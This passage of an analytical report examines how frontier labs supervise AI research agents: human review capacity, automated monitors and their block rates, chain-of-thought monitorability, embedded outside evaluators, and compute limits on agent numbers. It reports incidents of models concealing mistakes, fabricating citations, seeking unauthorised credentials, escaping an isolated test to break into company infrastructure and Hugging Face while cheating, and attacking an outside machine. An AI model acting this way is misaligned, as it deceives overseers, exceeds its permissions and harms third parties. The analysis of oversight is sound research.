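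Bodkin and colleagues' audits also save less time than their number suggests. An audit meeting might last ninety minutes, but the researchers can pass only if they understood the work when they approved it. They don't know in advance which projects the auditors will choose, so they would have to spend time understanding every one. If a project fails, the company would have to pause any release that depends on it, so a company that had stopped reading its agents' work would face delays. No frontier developer has yet tried these audits.

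When a program can score the results, a researcher can judge the results of a two-day search in a few seconds by reading the final score. But the score doesn't show how the agent obtained it. Chen and colleagues caught their agents cheating by having an AI monitor search the records, not by looking at the scores. Other research has no score, or the result that matters arrives months later. A company that waited for it would lose the chance to correct the agent along the way.

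AI reviewers save the most time, because a company can add them as fast as it adds agents. They can also find things that people miss. The bugs in Anthropic's retrospective test had all got past the company's engineers, and the AI reviewer would have caught a third of them and missed the rest. The test measured the benefit of adding AI review to human review, so it doesn't show what would happen if AI review replaced human review.

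AI reviewers are probably weakest on the parts of research that take people the most time to check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) summarises the results of new tests that call for judgment, which METR published in November 2026. Models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. They also designed new tests of AI systems, none of which METR's staff considered useful. A reviewer based on the same model as the agent may also share its blind spots. Bodkin and colleagues argue that, until somebody shows that AI review is adequate, companies should not treat it as a substitute for people who understand the work.

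A company could also concentrate its reviewers on the riskiest work. If 5% of the 90,000 daily runs affected the core model, the security systems or the software that records what agents do, 563 full-time reviewers could give each of those 4,500 runs an hour's review. That is less than a third of the staff needed to review every run for ten minutes. It would be a sensible use of limited time and would protect some of the systems that agents in the takeover scenarios exploit. But no person would look at the other 85,500 runs, and software, quite possibly another agent, would almost certainly have to sort this many runs by risk.

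## Automated monitoring in place of human supervision

Anthropic sorts its agents' work by risk, and software does nearly all of the sorting. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, the September 2026 post that gave the company's count of 30,000 agents, also describes this process. The delegation premise assumes that agents are loosely supervised, and the post's figures are the best public evidence of how far that is true at a real developer.

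### From an agent's command to a person

Suppose an agent working on the duplicate filter runs short of disk space and decides to delete an old copy of the training data. An automated monitor checks the command before it runs and either allows or blocks it. Mint reports that all of the agents' actions go through this online monitor, usually within seconds.

If the monitor allows the deletion, a separate offline system later analyses the record of the agent's work. It is meant to catch problems that develop gradually or across several agents, which a check of one command could easily miss. Records that the system flags go to another automated review, and a person sees only the highest-priority ones.

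| Stage | What it covers | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Online monitor, before the action | Over 1 billion decisions in August 2026 | One in 47,000 blocked, or about 21,000 in the month |
| Offline monitor, after the action | Transcripts of the agents' work | About 100,000 flagged a week |
| Further automated review | The flagged transcripts | About 50 a week sent to people |
| Human review | About 50 cases a week | |

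People therefore see about 0.05% of the flagged transcripts. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* gives the flagging rate as one to two transcripts per 1,000, which implies that the offline system reads 50 to 100 million transcripts a week. Agents working in eight-hour runs could not produce nearly that many, so a transcript is probably a short piece of a session, or the system also covers other agents. Either way, people see at most about one in a million of all transcripts through this system.

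People also review few of the blocked actions this way. Even if all of the roughly 220 cases sent to people in August had begun with a block, they would account for only about 1% of the blocks. The engineer who started the agent may also notice that something stopped it. Anthropic has some more direct alarms too. For its external security tests, it has built a classifier that can block an action and alert a human in real time, according to Business Today's *Anthropic resumes Claude testing after real world hacks*.

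### What a low block rate can mean

A monitor that blocks one decision in 47,000 may be watching very well-behaved agents, or it may be missing most of what they do wrong. Let b be the share of decisions that are harmful, d the share of harmful decisions that the monitor catches, and f the share of harmless decisions that it blocks by mistake. Then

block rate = b × d + (1 − b) × f

Anthropic has published the number of blocks, which is compatible with very different numbers of missed harmful decisions. If all 21,000 blocks in August were correct, the monitor missed about 2,300 harmful decisions if it catches 90% of them, and about 189,000 if it catches 10%. If 95% of the blocks were false alarms and the monitor catches 90% of harmful decisions, it missed about 120.

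The low rate does show that false alarms are very rare as a share of all decisions, because f cannot be much higher than the block rate. Companies have good reason to want this, since a monitor that wrongly stopped 1% of a billion monthly decisions would interrupt their agents ten million times a month. But a monitor usually avoids false alarms partly by blocking only the clearest cases, which lets more of the doubtful ones through. The offline system can flag more of these doubtful cases because a wrong flag doesn't stop anyone's work.

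Anthropic proposes measuring oversight by coverage, latency and escalation rate, according to Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026). Coverage is how much of the agents' activity the monitors check, latency is how quickly a review happens, and escalation rate is how often a case goes on to further review. None of them shows how much the monitors miss in the activity they check.

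A company can estimate how much misbehaviour a monitor catches by planting known misbehaviour and counting how much of it the monitor finds. OpenAI has done this with an agent that tries to sabotage code changes, and OpenAI's latest monitor had a perfect score. According to IT Brief UK, OpenAI cautions that this test is in several respects easier for the monitor than real use.

Anthropic has published a detection rate for a different system, in which Claude assesses its own conversations with customers. According to Business Today's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity*, the system identifies 78% of the potentially harmful conversations that a more expensive classifier flags, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%. These figures measure agreement between two automated systems, so they do not count harmful conversations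 that both miss. A comparable figure for the agents inside the company would still be more informative than the block rate.

People could also read a random sample of the decisions the monitor allowed. To be 95% confident that the monitor misses fewer harmful decisions than it blocks, they would have to read about 141,000 and find none harmful. At a minute each, this would take 59 people one working week. Anthropic could do this as an occasional audit, although some decisions would take much longer than a minute to understand.

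A monitoring system can also raise no flags because it isn't running. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's classifiers for biological-weapons misuse did not run on about 133 million exchanges between its models and some 50,000 contractors. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* explains that a setting meant for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging. This case involved human contractors, so it isn't evidence that Anthropic's agents go unmonitored, but it shows why a claim of complete coverage needs checking. The 100% figure also applies to only one platform, though it is the company's most used.

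Misconduct discovered later is another source of evidence. In September 2026 Anthropic disclosed a newly discovered case in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had attacked an outside organisation's machine during a security test. SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models' 'biased reasoning'* dates the attack to January, about eight months earlier. The attack happened in a test environment that another company had built, so it does not show that the internal monitors failed. But it does show that serious misconduct can go undetected for months, and a monthly count of blocks would not reflect it in the meantime.

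### Six incidents at OpenAI

In the same week as Anthropic's figures, OpenAI disclosed six incidents from the previous six months in which its models had behaved in unexpected or concerning ways. Scripps News reports that models had concealed mistakes, fabricated a citation, sought credentials they were not authorised to have, uploaded files to the public internet, and communicated between environments that OpenAI had meant to isolate.

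The six incidents in half a year are only those that OpenAI found and chose to disclose. Six would be a very small total for a company whose agents run for longer than its researchers work. OpenAI published them with a framework for tracking, investigating and reporting such behaviour, which it describes as voluntary because the industry has no common standard. Until companies use the same rules, a developer may disclose more incidents simply because it looks harder for them.

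The incidents also differ in how easily a monitor could catch them. A monitor can block an upload to the public internet before the command runs. A fabricated citation looks like ordinary text, so somebody has to look for the source to find out that it doesn't exist. To detect a concealed mistake, a reviewer has to compare the agent's report with what the agent did. So a company can screen every action and still check very few results, and in research a false result may do as much damage as a forbidden command.

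### Reading the agent's reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they act, and a monitor can read it along with the command. In the disk-space example, the deletion alone is ambiguous. The monitor can judge it better if the agent first wrote that it had checked for a second copy of the data, or that the data would reveal an error in its last report. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) gives this reason for monitoring the reasoning, and says that doing so can be far more effective than monitoring actions and final answers alone.

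The method works only as long as the reasoning shows what the model is doing. OpenAI calls this property monitorability, and its paper *Monitoring Monitorability* measured it in a range of leading models. Most were fairly but not perfectly monitorable, and models that reasoned at greater length were generally easier to monitor. Reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training that rewards a model for good results, might reduce monitorability by changing how the model writes its reasoning. The paper found no material loss from reinforcement learning at the scale used at the time.

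That finding dates from December 2025, about nine months before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, and the paper limited it to the scale of training then in use, so it is weak evidence about the models that now do OpenAI's research. In November 2026, Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, began to study inside OpenAI, among other questions, whether training has given models an incentive to work against their developers and whether the relevant reasoning would be detectable.

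If monitorability did fall, a company could restore some of it. The paper found that a smaller model that reasons for longer can match a larger one that reasons briefly, and is easier to monitor, but needs more computing power to run. Letting a weak monitor reason for longer also helped it monitor a stronger agent. Both remedies take computing power that the company could otherwise use for research.

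### The cost in computing power

In the week of 13 to 20 July 2026, Anthropic devoted about 6% of its computing power for AI research and development to safety work. For AI-driven research, the share was about 12%. According to Infobae's account of Anthropic's measurements, safety work includes alignment, evaluation and interpretability, which is the study of what happens inside a model. This category is much broader than safety monitoring, which is how Scripps News describes it. Monitoring alone could therefore account for well under 12%.

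Anthropic considers both figures conservative. Business Today adds that computing power is an imperfect measure of safety effort, because some safety research depends more on human expertise. One week is also a small sample, so a large evaluation or a pause in training could change the share a lot.

The cost of monitoring depends on how much of the agents' work the monitor reads and how expensive the monitor is to run. A monitor that read everything and cost a tenth as much per session as the agent would add 10% to the computing bill. Doubling the number of agents would double the cost of monitoring, so the cost per agent doesn't fall as a company grows unless the company uses a weaker monitor or checks less of the work. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain uses a weaker monitor, leaving most of the monitoring to the old Agent-2.

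People are also spending more time on safety, but this time has probably grown far more slowly than the agents' running time. At OpenAI, documented working time on safety and alignment rose 77% between January and September 2026, partly because of new hires and partly because existing researchers moved into this work.

### Outside evaluators inside the companies

Almost all of these figures come from the companies themselves. On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company, and Sam Altman made the same pledge for OpenAI. Both companies had begun doing so by December, on different terms.

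Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October. Six METR employees received company hardware, office space and access to internal tools broadly comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. METR can publish its findings without prior approval, but Anthropic can require it to remove information in a few narrow categories, such as customer data and details of model architecture. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.

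METR is the only evaluator at the top of a three-tier system. At the bottom, organisations such as the biosecurity group SecureBio carry out narrower reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic compares the scheme to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs thinks the comparison works against Anthropic, because large banks get teams of examiners with decades of established practice. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," he says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He expects them to spend most of their time keeping up with the documents.

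In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Few outsiders could have challenged the company on this point, because METR relied on a private version of the report and other unpublished data. The review was part of the same project as METR's study of Anthropic's pace. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said in a statement reproduced by ETV Bharat that this work began well before the embedded evaluators and is separate from them.

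OpenAI had tried a small version of the idea before Altman's pledge. METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher for three weeks in July and August. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers found weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring. OpenAI says it has fixed them, but the evaluators have not verified this.

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes the division of work:

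- Apollo Research will study whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether the safeguards would detect it.
- METR will assess alignment and monitoring, with a focus on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.
- Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests.
- Goodfire will analyse the inner workings of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

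Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says its team of six will work inside OpenAI for four months, so its conclusions are unlikely before spring 2027. OpenAI gives each evaluator the access it considers necessary for the particular assessment. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes this as much more restrictive than the "employee level" access Altman had promised.

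Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of partners but concludes that the pilot does not meet the pledge. Under the publication rules he quotes, Apollo cannot publish what it learns from conversations with staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. However, OpenAI cannot demand a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how any redaction or refusal affects its conclusions.

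These evaluators can find out whether the companies' supervision works, but none of them supervises the agents day to day. METR's assessment of monitoring at OpenAI could produce a detection rate, which Anthropic's figures don't include.

### Is this loose supervision?

One can reasonably argue that Anthropic supervises its agents closely. No company could have people check a billion decisions a month, and few human employees work under a system that examines every action before it takes effect. People who review large amounts of work often approve it without comment, as the software company that He and colleagues studied found. Anthropic has also argued, in a passage that the website jc-aiwiki quotes, that requiring people to approve every action would add friction without necessarily making agents safer. It thinks the important thing is whether people can monitor agents effectively and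 intervene.

The same figures also support the opposite reading, since hardly any of the agents' activity reaches a person through the monitoring system. They somewhat understate human involvement, because engineers still assign most tasks and read at least some of the results, in addition to the 50 weekly cases. But an engineer who relies on an agent's summary sees only what the agent has reported, and a monitor that looks for dangerous actions does not check whether an experiment supports its conclusion.

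"Loosely supervised" therefore fairly describes how much people see and understand of the agents' work, but the work is still monitored automatically. OpenBrain also screens all of Agent-4's code, so universal screening would distinguish Anthropic from OpenBrain only if Anthropic's monitors catch most serious misconduct, which can't be determined from the block rate.

Automated monitoring also removes much of the staffing problem that might otherwise slow delegation. If each of the 50 weekly cases takes an hour, one or two people can handle all of them. With ten times as many agents and the same escalation rate, the company would need about 13 people. If it instead sent people only the 50 most serious cases each week, it would need no more staff. Infobae reports Anthropic's view that individual agents rarely misbehave but that the consequences of a single decision could grow as automation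 increases. If the number of human reviews stayed fixed during that growth, people would check a shrinking share of these decisions.

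## Whether compute for experiments limits the number of AI researchers

Automated monitoring lets a company run more agents without hiring more people to watch them, but it doesn't increase the supply of chips. Agents need chips both to generate their text and commands and to test their ideas. The computing power needed to run an agent falls as companies find more efficient ways to run models. But a test that trains a small model on 500 chips for a week occupies those chips whether a person or an agent thought of it.

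*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an Epoch AI estimate that OpenAI used only about 10% of its research and development compute in 2024 for final training runs and the rest for experiments, meaning training that did not directly shape a public product. Running agents took very little compute in 2024, but OpenAI reported in July 2026 that internal coding agents' share of its research compute had grown 100-fold in six months. That growth means the share must have started below 1%.

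### When experiments queue for chips

Suppose a company has enough chips to train 100 trial models a week, and its researchers propose about 100 trials a week. It then adds agents that propose another 900 a week. The company can still run only 100 trials, so the rest wait. If one trial in twenty leads to an improvement, the company finds five improvements a week, as before.

The agents may still help by catching bugs before a run starts. If ten of the 100 runs used to crash, fixing them all would give the company 11% more results. Agents can also design tests that need fewer chips. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, point out that researchers can make up for some computing power by planning experiments more carefully or trying ideas on small models first. A team that could learn as much from a model a thousandth of the size could run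 a thousand times as many tests.

Sceptics reply that somebody eventually has to test an idea at close to full scale. For example, the method Anthropic's agents developed for supervising a stronger model did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

Researchers who work in parallel also duplicate each other's work. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) accounts for this in a model of AI research where doubling research effort can produce less than double the rate of progress. The model leaves out experiment compute, which the paper acknowledges could be a bottleneck. Agents that run on the same AI model may duplicate each other's work more than people do, as Chen and colleagues' agents did when they worked on sycophancy.

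### The production function

Economists describe how inputs combine into output with a production function. Whitfill and Wu use one with a constant elasticity of substitution:

F(K, L) = [γK^ρ + (1 − γ)L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

F is effective research effort, K is the computing power available for research, L is research labour from people or agents, and γ is the weight on computing power. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how readily one input can replace the other. If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of computing power, a company that minimises its costs will use σ% more computing power per researcher. When σ is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, and a company can make up for scarce computing power with more labour. When σ is below 1, they are complements, and extra labour adds less and less until the company gets more computing power. When σ is exactly 1, the formula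 becomes K^γ × L^(1−γ), the Cobb-Douglas function.

To see how much this matters, give both inputs equal weight (γ = ½) and start with K = L = 1, so that F = 1. Then keep compute fixed and add labour. At σ = 0.5, ρ is −1 and

F = 1/(½ + ½ × 1/L)

As labour grows without limit, the second term in the brackets vanishes and F approaches 2. An infinite number of researchers would only double the research effort. At σ = 5/6, or about 0.83, ρ is −0.2 and

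F = (½ + ½ × L^(−0.2))^(−5)

This approaches 2⁵, or 32. The table shows research effort as a multiple of its starting level. The last column uses one of Whitfill and Wu's estimates.

| Research labour | σ = 0.5 | σ ≈ 0.83 | σ = 1 | σ = 2.58 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.33 | 1.40 | 1.41 | 1.47 |
| 10 times | 1.8 | 2.8 | 3.2 | 4.6 |
| 100 times | 1.98 | 6.0 | 10 | 35 |
| 1,000 times | 2.00 | 10 | 32 | 330 |
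| Unlimited | 2 | 32 | No limit | No limit |

Tom Davidson's research note for Forethought, *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), describes the need for compute-heavy experiments as one of the strongest objections to a software intelligence explosion, in which AI improves AI algorithms ever faster without additional hardware. But this bottleneck could take effect late, depending on σ, the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute. At σ ≈ 0.83, a company with ten times as much labour gains almost as much as it would at σ = 1, where there is no ceiling. At σ = 0.5, the same increase already achieves about four-fifths of the possible gain.

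The ceiling also depends on the weight given to compute, γ. At σ = 0.5 the ceiling is 1/γ, so it falls from 2 to 1.33 if compute's weight rises from one-half to three-quarters. Cunningham and colleagues show that when a company minimises its costs, an input's share of spending equals the percentage by which output rises when the company uses 1% more of that input. In the example, that percentage initially equals the input's weight. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an Epoch AI estimate that researchers' pay made up about a third of the cost of training models. If compute made up the other two-thirds, its weight would also be two-thirds, and the ceiling would be 1.5 instead of 2 at σ = 0.5, and about 7.6 instead of 32 at σ ≈ 0.83.

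But a company may not have the right balance of chips and researchers. If its supply of chips has grown much faster than its staff, it may have too few people who can use them well, and extra labour would be worth more than these figures imply. At the extreme, a company with a huge cluster and one researcher would gain enormously from hiring more, even if σ were very low.

### Two estimates from the same data

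Whitfill and Wu tried to measure σ by comparing research compute per employee at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024 with the ratio of wages to the price of compute. The two versions of their model gave opposite results.

One version of the estimate counts raw computing power. Chips became much cheaper relative to wages over the decade, and the companies used far more of them per employee. It looks as if the companies could easily substitute chips for labor, and the estimate of σ is 2.58.

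The other version counts how many experiments a company can run at close to the size of its main models. Those models grew so quickly that each such experiment became more expensive, even though computing power became cheaper. The cost of an experiment rose faster than wages, but the companies did not shift their spending towards staff as they would have if substitution were easy. The estimate of σ is −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, although a negative elasticity is impossible in this model. If the elasticity is zero, more researchers without more experiments would add nothing.

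Neither estimate is strong evidence. Both use only 27 observations, each of one company in one year, and Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute. Instead, they took a news report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company and year. As they acknowledge, this assumes that the number of near-frontier experiments is constant, so the second estimate could be badly wrong. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used nine times as much compute for experiments as for final training runs in 2024. The definitions may differ, and using the wrong ratio would not matter if the true ratio had stayed constant, but a 27-fold difference between estimates for a single year gives little confidence in the assumption.

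Whitfill and Wu report that their results kept the same general pattern in every check. In one check, which calculated the price of computing power differently, the raw-compute estimate of σ fell to 0.89, just below 1, so labour and compute would technically be complements. But how far σ is below 1 matters more than whether it is below 1, because with equal weights, this estimate would put the ceiling at about 325 times the starting level, far beyond any increase that a developer could expect soon.

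The model also treats all labour as equally good. In an Anthropic survey cited by METR (2026), only 4 of 18 respondents thought that Claude Mythos Preview could replace an entry-level researcher, even after three months of work on the software around it. Counting agents that need direction from a person as full researchers could overstate L by a wide margin.

Cunningham and colleagues suggest randomly giving teams different amounts of labour and compute. They say this would be expensive, so they also propose asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. Judging by the table, doubling seems too small a change to ask about. Doubling labour raises research effort by 33% at σ = 0.5 and by 47% at σ = 2.58, and few managers could tell the two apart. Asking about ten or a hundred times as many researchers would separate the theories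 better, but managers would have no experience to base an answer on.

### The supply of chips

So far, developers' supply of compute has grown, rather than staying fixed as these examples assume. Cunningham and colleagues cite Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year and that frontier developers' total staff grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025. Chips and staff therefore grew at broadly similar rates.

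Running time for OpenAI's agents rose 11-fold per researcher in the five months to October 2026. If OpenAI's compute grew at the worldwide rate, it rose only about 1.6-fold over the same period. Each hour of agent work would then have had roughly a seventh as much compute available as in May, or less if the number of researchers also grew. This drop would matter a great deal if each hour of agent work produced an experiment to run, but not if the agents were mostly fixing bugs.

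The number of experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI was at a record high in August 2026 as the company's compute grew, and OpenAI does not report a stall. But the experiments might have been smaller, since the count doesn't measure size. OpenAI calls compute a "gating factor" that may become more important as other bottlenecks ease. When it restricted work on GPT-6 Astra in August, other models took up most of the freed compute within a week, which suggests that plenty of experiments were waiting.

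According to Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026), the world's AI computing capacity has grown by a factor of 1,000 since the start of 2022. That may be too high, since Epoch AI's growth rate would imply a factor of about 200 by mid-2026. The newsletter attributes the growth partly to temporary conditions, such as an existing chip industry that could switch quickly from video games to AI. Cunningham and colleagues think shortages of power or capital could slow further growth. They also cite reporting by *The Economist* that at least 20 American data centre projects were cancelled because of local opposition in the first three months of 2026.

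Running an agent for an afternoon takes few chips, so a developer facing a chip shortage could keep running agents while it rationed larger experiments. It could then have as many agents as before but fewer chances to test what they propose.

### From faster staff to faster progress

The same trade-off explains why people disagree about how much a given uplift speeds up AI development. Anthropic uses a doubling of its overall progress as a warning threshold for the risks of automated research. It estimates that a doubling would take roughly a fortyfold uplift, and that estimate affects when it would consider the threshold crossed.

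Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research based his much lower figure on a Cobb-Douglas function:

research progress = labour^0.55 × compute^0.45

If everyone at the company works four times as fast and compute stays the same, research progress becomes about 2.15 times as fast. Greenblatt attributes about two-thirds of AI progress to better algorithms and a third to larger training runs, which faster staff don't affect. Overall progress is then about 1.75 times as fast (⅔ × 2.15 + ⅓). Staff would have to work about 5.3 times as fast to double the overall rate of progress.

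Greenblatt is unsure about the exponents and considers values for labour between 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible. A 3.7-fold gain would be enough at 0.7, and about a 21-fold gain at 0.3. Anthropic's fortyfold figure would be right if the exponent were about 0.25, and could also be right if labour and compute are strong complements. With equal weights and σ = 0.5, research effort can at most double, so overall progress could be at most 1.67 times as fast, however productive the staff became. Greenblatt called on Anthropic to publish the model behind its figure or let outsiders review it.

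Later evidence favours a lower threshold. When METR estimated, with much uncertainty, that Anthropic's pace had about doubled, the company's staff put their uplift at around twelvefold. Anthropic's conversion from uplift to pace would hold only if the staff had underestimated their gains by a factor of three, and people who use AI tend to overestimate their gains.

Cunningham and colleagues ask a harder question, whether progress could keep accelerating without any growth in staff or compute. In their model, this requires the following product to exceed 1:

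return to research effort × effect of AI capability on research effort × effect of better algorithms on AI capability

They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index and estimate the return at about 1 and the effect of algorithms at about 6.5. A one-point rise in the index would therefore have to increase research productivity by at least 15% (1/6.5 ≈ 0.15). Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. At that time, studies had found no clear benefit from AI in engineering. If staff became four times as productive over those 16 points, each point increased their productivity by about 9% (4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09).

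By this rough calculation, the feedback has a little more than half the required strength. The true value may be lower, because staff probably overestimated their gains and labour is only one part of research. It may also have risen since, because 9% is an average over a period in which each new model seemed to help more than the last. At the required 15% per point over the same range, staff would have become about nine times as productive (1.15¹⁶ ≈ 9.4).

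A developer would have reason to want more agents even without self-sustaining acceleration, because a 50% faster research programme would be a large advantage over a rival. Cunningham and colleagues also distinguish being able to automate research from deciding to do so. A company could have agents that were as good as its researchers and cost the same, and still employ people, for example because regulators required it.

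### What OpenAI's researchers would give up

In OpenAI's survey, the median answers were that a team would give up 30% of its compute or 40% of its headcount for three months of coding agents. These answers imply a much smaller uplift than staff at Anthropic reported. Suppose agents multiply a team's labour by a. If 60% of the team with agents does as well as the full team without them, then 0.6 × a = 1, so a is about 1.67. For the compute answer, Greenblatt's function gives a^0.55 × 0.7^0.45 = 1, so a is about 1.34. Both are far below fourfold, let alone twelvefold.

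The question itself may explain part of the difference. Respondents may have assumed they would lose only the newest agents and keep older ones, in which case their answers measure the value of the latest improvement. Some may have disliked the idea of trading away colleagues. The trade was also hypothetical, as Infobae notes, so respondents did not lose any chips by giving a high number.

Even if everyone answered accurately, the survey would measure the value of having any agents, which can be high when the value of adding more is zero. Suppose chips and labour are perfect complements, and a team without agents has only enough people to use 70% of its chips. The team would lose nothing by giving up the other 30% in exchange for agents. But once it has enough agents to use all its chips, more agents would add nothing. The survey is therefore evidence that OpenAI's teams would be short of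 labour without agents, but not that they would benefit from more agents than they have.

Outsiders could learn more from how a company actually divides its chips. Cunningham and colleagues argue that spending shares show what a company believes each input contributes, even if it divides its budget imperfectly. They found almost no public data on how much developers spend running agents for research. OpenAI's 100-fold increase shows that the company came to value agents much more in early 2026, but it doesn't show how much of the company's compute they now use.

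### How many agents, and who picks the experiments

Running agents takes chips away from experiments, so a company can run too many. Suppose agents doing as much work as the whole research staff use 1% of the company's research compute. With equal weights and σ = 0.5, research effort peaks when agents do about eight times the staff's work. They then use about 8% of the compute, and research effort is two-thirds higher than with no agents. Beyond that point, an extra agent adds less than the experiments it displaces. At σ ≈ 0.83, the peak comes at about 31 times the staff's work, and research effort more than triples.

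Under these caps, a company with 1,000 researchers would want agents to do the work of at least 8,000 people, even on the more pessimistic assumption. But if the agents took 10% of the compute instead of 1%, the best amount of agent work at σ = 0.5 would be only about 1.6 times the staff's work. Better models would also change the number of agents, because a company might prefer a few very capable agents to many weaker ones. So scarce compute could keep the number of useful agents well below what the hardware could run, but it probably doesn't keep a large developer below the thousands that the delegation premise requires.

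Scarce compute also changes which work is worth delegating. The company that can train 100 trial models a week gains little from faster coding once the queue is full, but it gains a lot from choosing better tests. If 5% of the tests people pick succeed, and agents could raise that to 8%, the company would find eight improvements a week instead of five. It would need 60% more chips to get the same result with people choosing. When chips are the scarcest input, the company therefore has the most to gain from handing over the decisions that OpenAI and Anthropic still leave to people.

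This incentive depends on agents choosing experiments better than people do, and the evidence so far suggests they don't. According to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*, OpenAI's staff think AI is worse than they are at picking promising directions and at judging the quality of code, data and scientific writing. In Anthropic's test of research decisions, models did better than people only when the researcher was about to take a detour. While agents remain worse at choosing, scarce compute is a reason to keep people in charge of which experiments run, because every bad choice wastes chips that another experiment could have used.

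A queue also reduces the work of human approval. If somebody spends ten minutes on each of the 100 tests, the reviews take about 17 hours a week, far less than it would take to review everything that thousands of agents write. When a test uses $10,000 of computing power, a $25 review is easy to justify. It becomes harder to justify if agents start to choose better than the reviewers, because each time a reviewer replaces a good test with a worse one, the company loses far more than $25. A company that recorded how often the agents' and the reviewers' choices succeeded could calculate that loss, and its managers would then need a reason other than research results to leave the choice with people.

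## Incidents, pauses and company safety rules

Safety could give managers that reason. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some of their own work after their agents got into computer systems they had no permission to enter, though the companies sometimes stopped late. Developers in takeover stories usually miss such warnings or carry on despite them, so it matters what the two companies stopped, for how long, and what they allowed afterwards.

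### A suspended model and a break-in

OpenAI suspended internal use of a model built for long tasks and later restored it on a limited basis, with new controls. IT Brief UK reports that when the model detected that a resource was missing, it tried to get into other computing jobs, including some that belonged to other employees. The outlet also reports that the model once found many stuck processes and issued a command that would have ended every process it could, but the command timed out before doing any damage.

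Several weeks after limited use resumed, OpenAI had seen no serious attempt to get around the controls. It had deliberately made the first version of the controls strict, and had since adjusted them to interrupt the model less often. That may well be sensible, since false alarms waste people's time, but it means the restrictions were tightest just after the suspension.

In the far more serious July case, OpenAI was testing how well several models could attack software. It had relaxed some safeguards for the test and tried to seal the models off from the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents got out and broke into parts of the company's research infrastructure and into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The agents, most of them copies of a research model that OpenAI had never meant to release, were largely trying to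 cheat on the test.

On 4 July, the agents' activity caused an outage in an internal OpenAI service. The security team opened an incident the next day, removed the access it knew about and rebuilt the service, and the tests resumed. By 8 July, agents had regained access to the internet. They broke into Hugging Face over the following days, and OpenAI did not notice until 19 July.

The second response affected much more of the company's research. On 20 July OpenAI shut down the service that runs isolated environments for training, and later restored it with heavy restrictions. It quarantined the research model and stopped frontier models in its research clusters from running code or using tools that could reach the internet until staff had checked each kind of work separately. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company paused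 reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release for two weeks. It held back its largest planned training run for longer, and that run was still on hold on 18 August. OpenAI describes the cost and the delay to its research as great.

Work resumed under closer monitoring. Before July, OpenAI had focused its monitoring on internal use of its best models and on frontier training runs, and did not monitor everything that used tools. The new system inspects a model's internal activity at every token (a fragment of text, usually a word or part of one). It passes anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators and pages staff in the most serious cases. OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. In July, 11 days passed between the agents' return to the internet and the first alert that led to action.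 The 30-minute limit would be a large improvement, but it does not help with misconduct the monitor misses.

OpenAI estimates that this monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it covers. At that rate, a company with enough chips for 30,000 unmonitored agents could run 25,000 monitored ones. The monitoring is expensive, but it wouldn't stop a developer from running thousands of agents.

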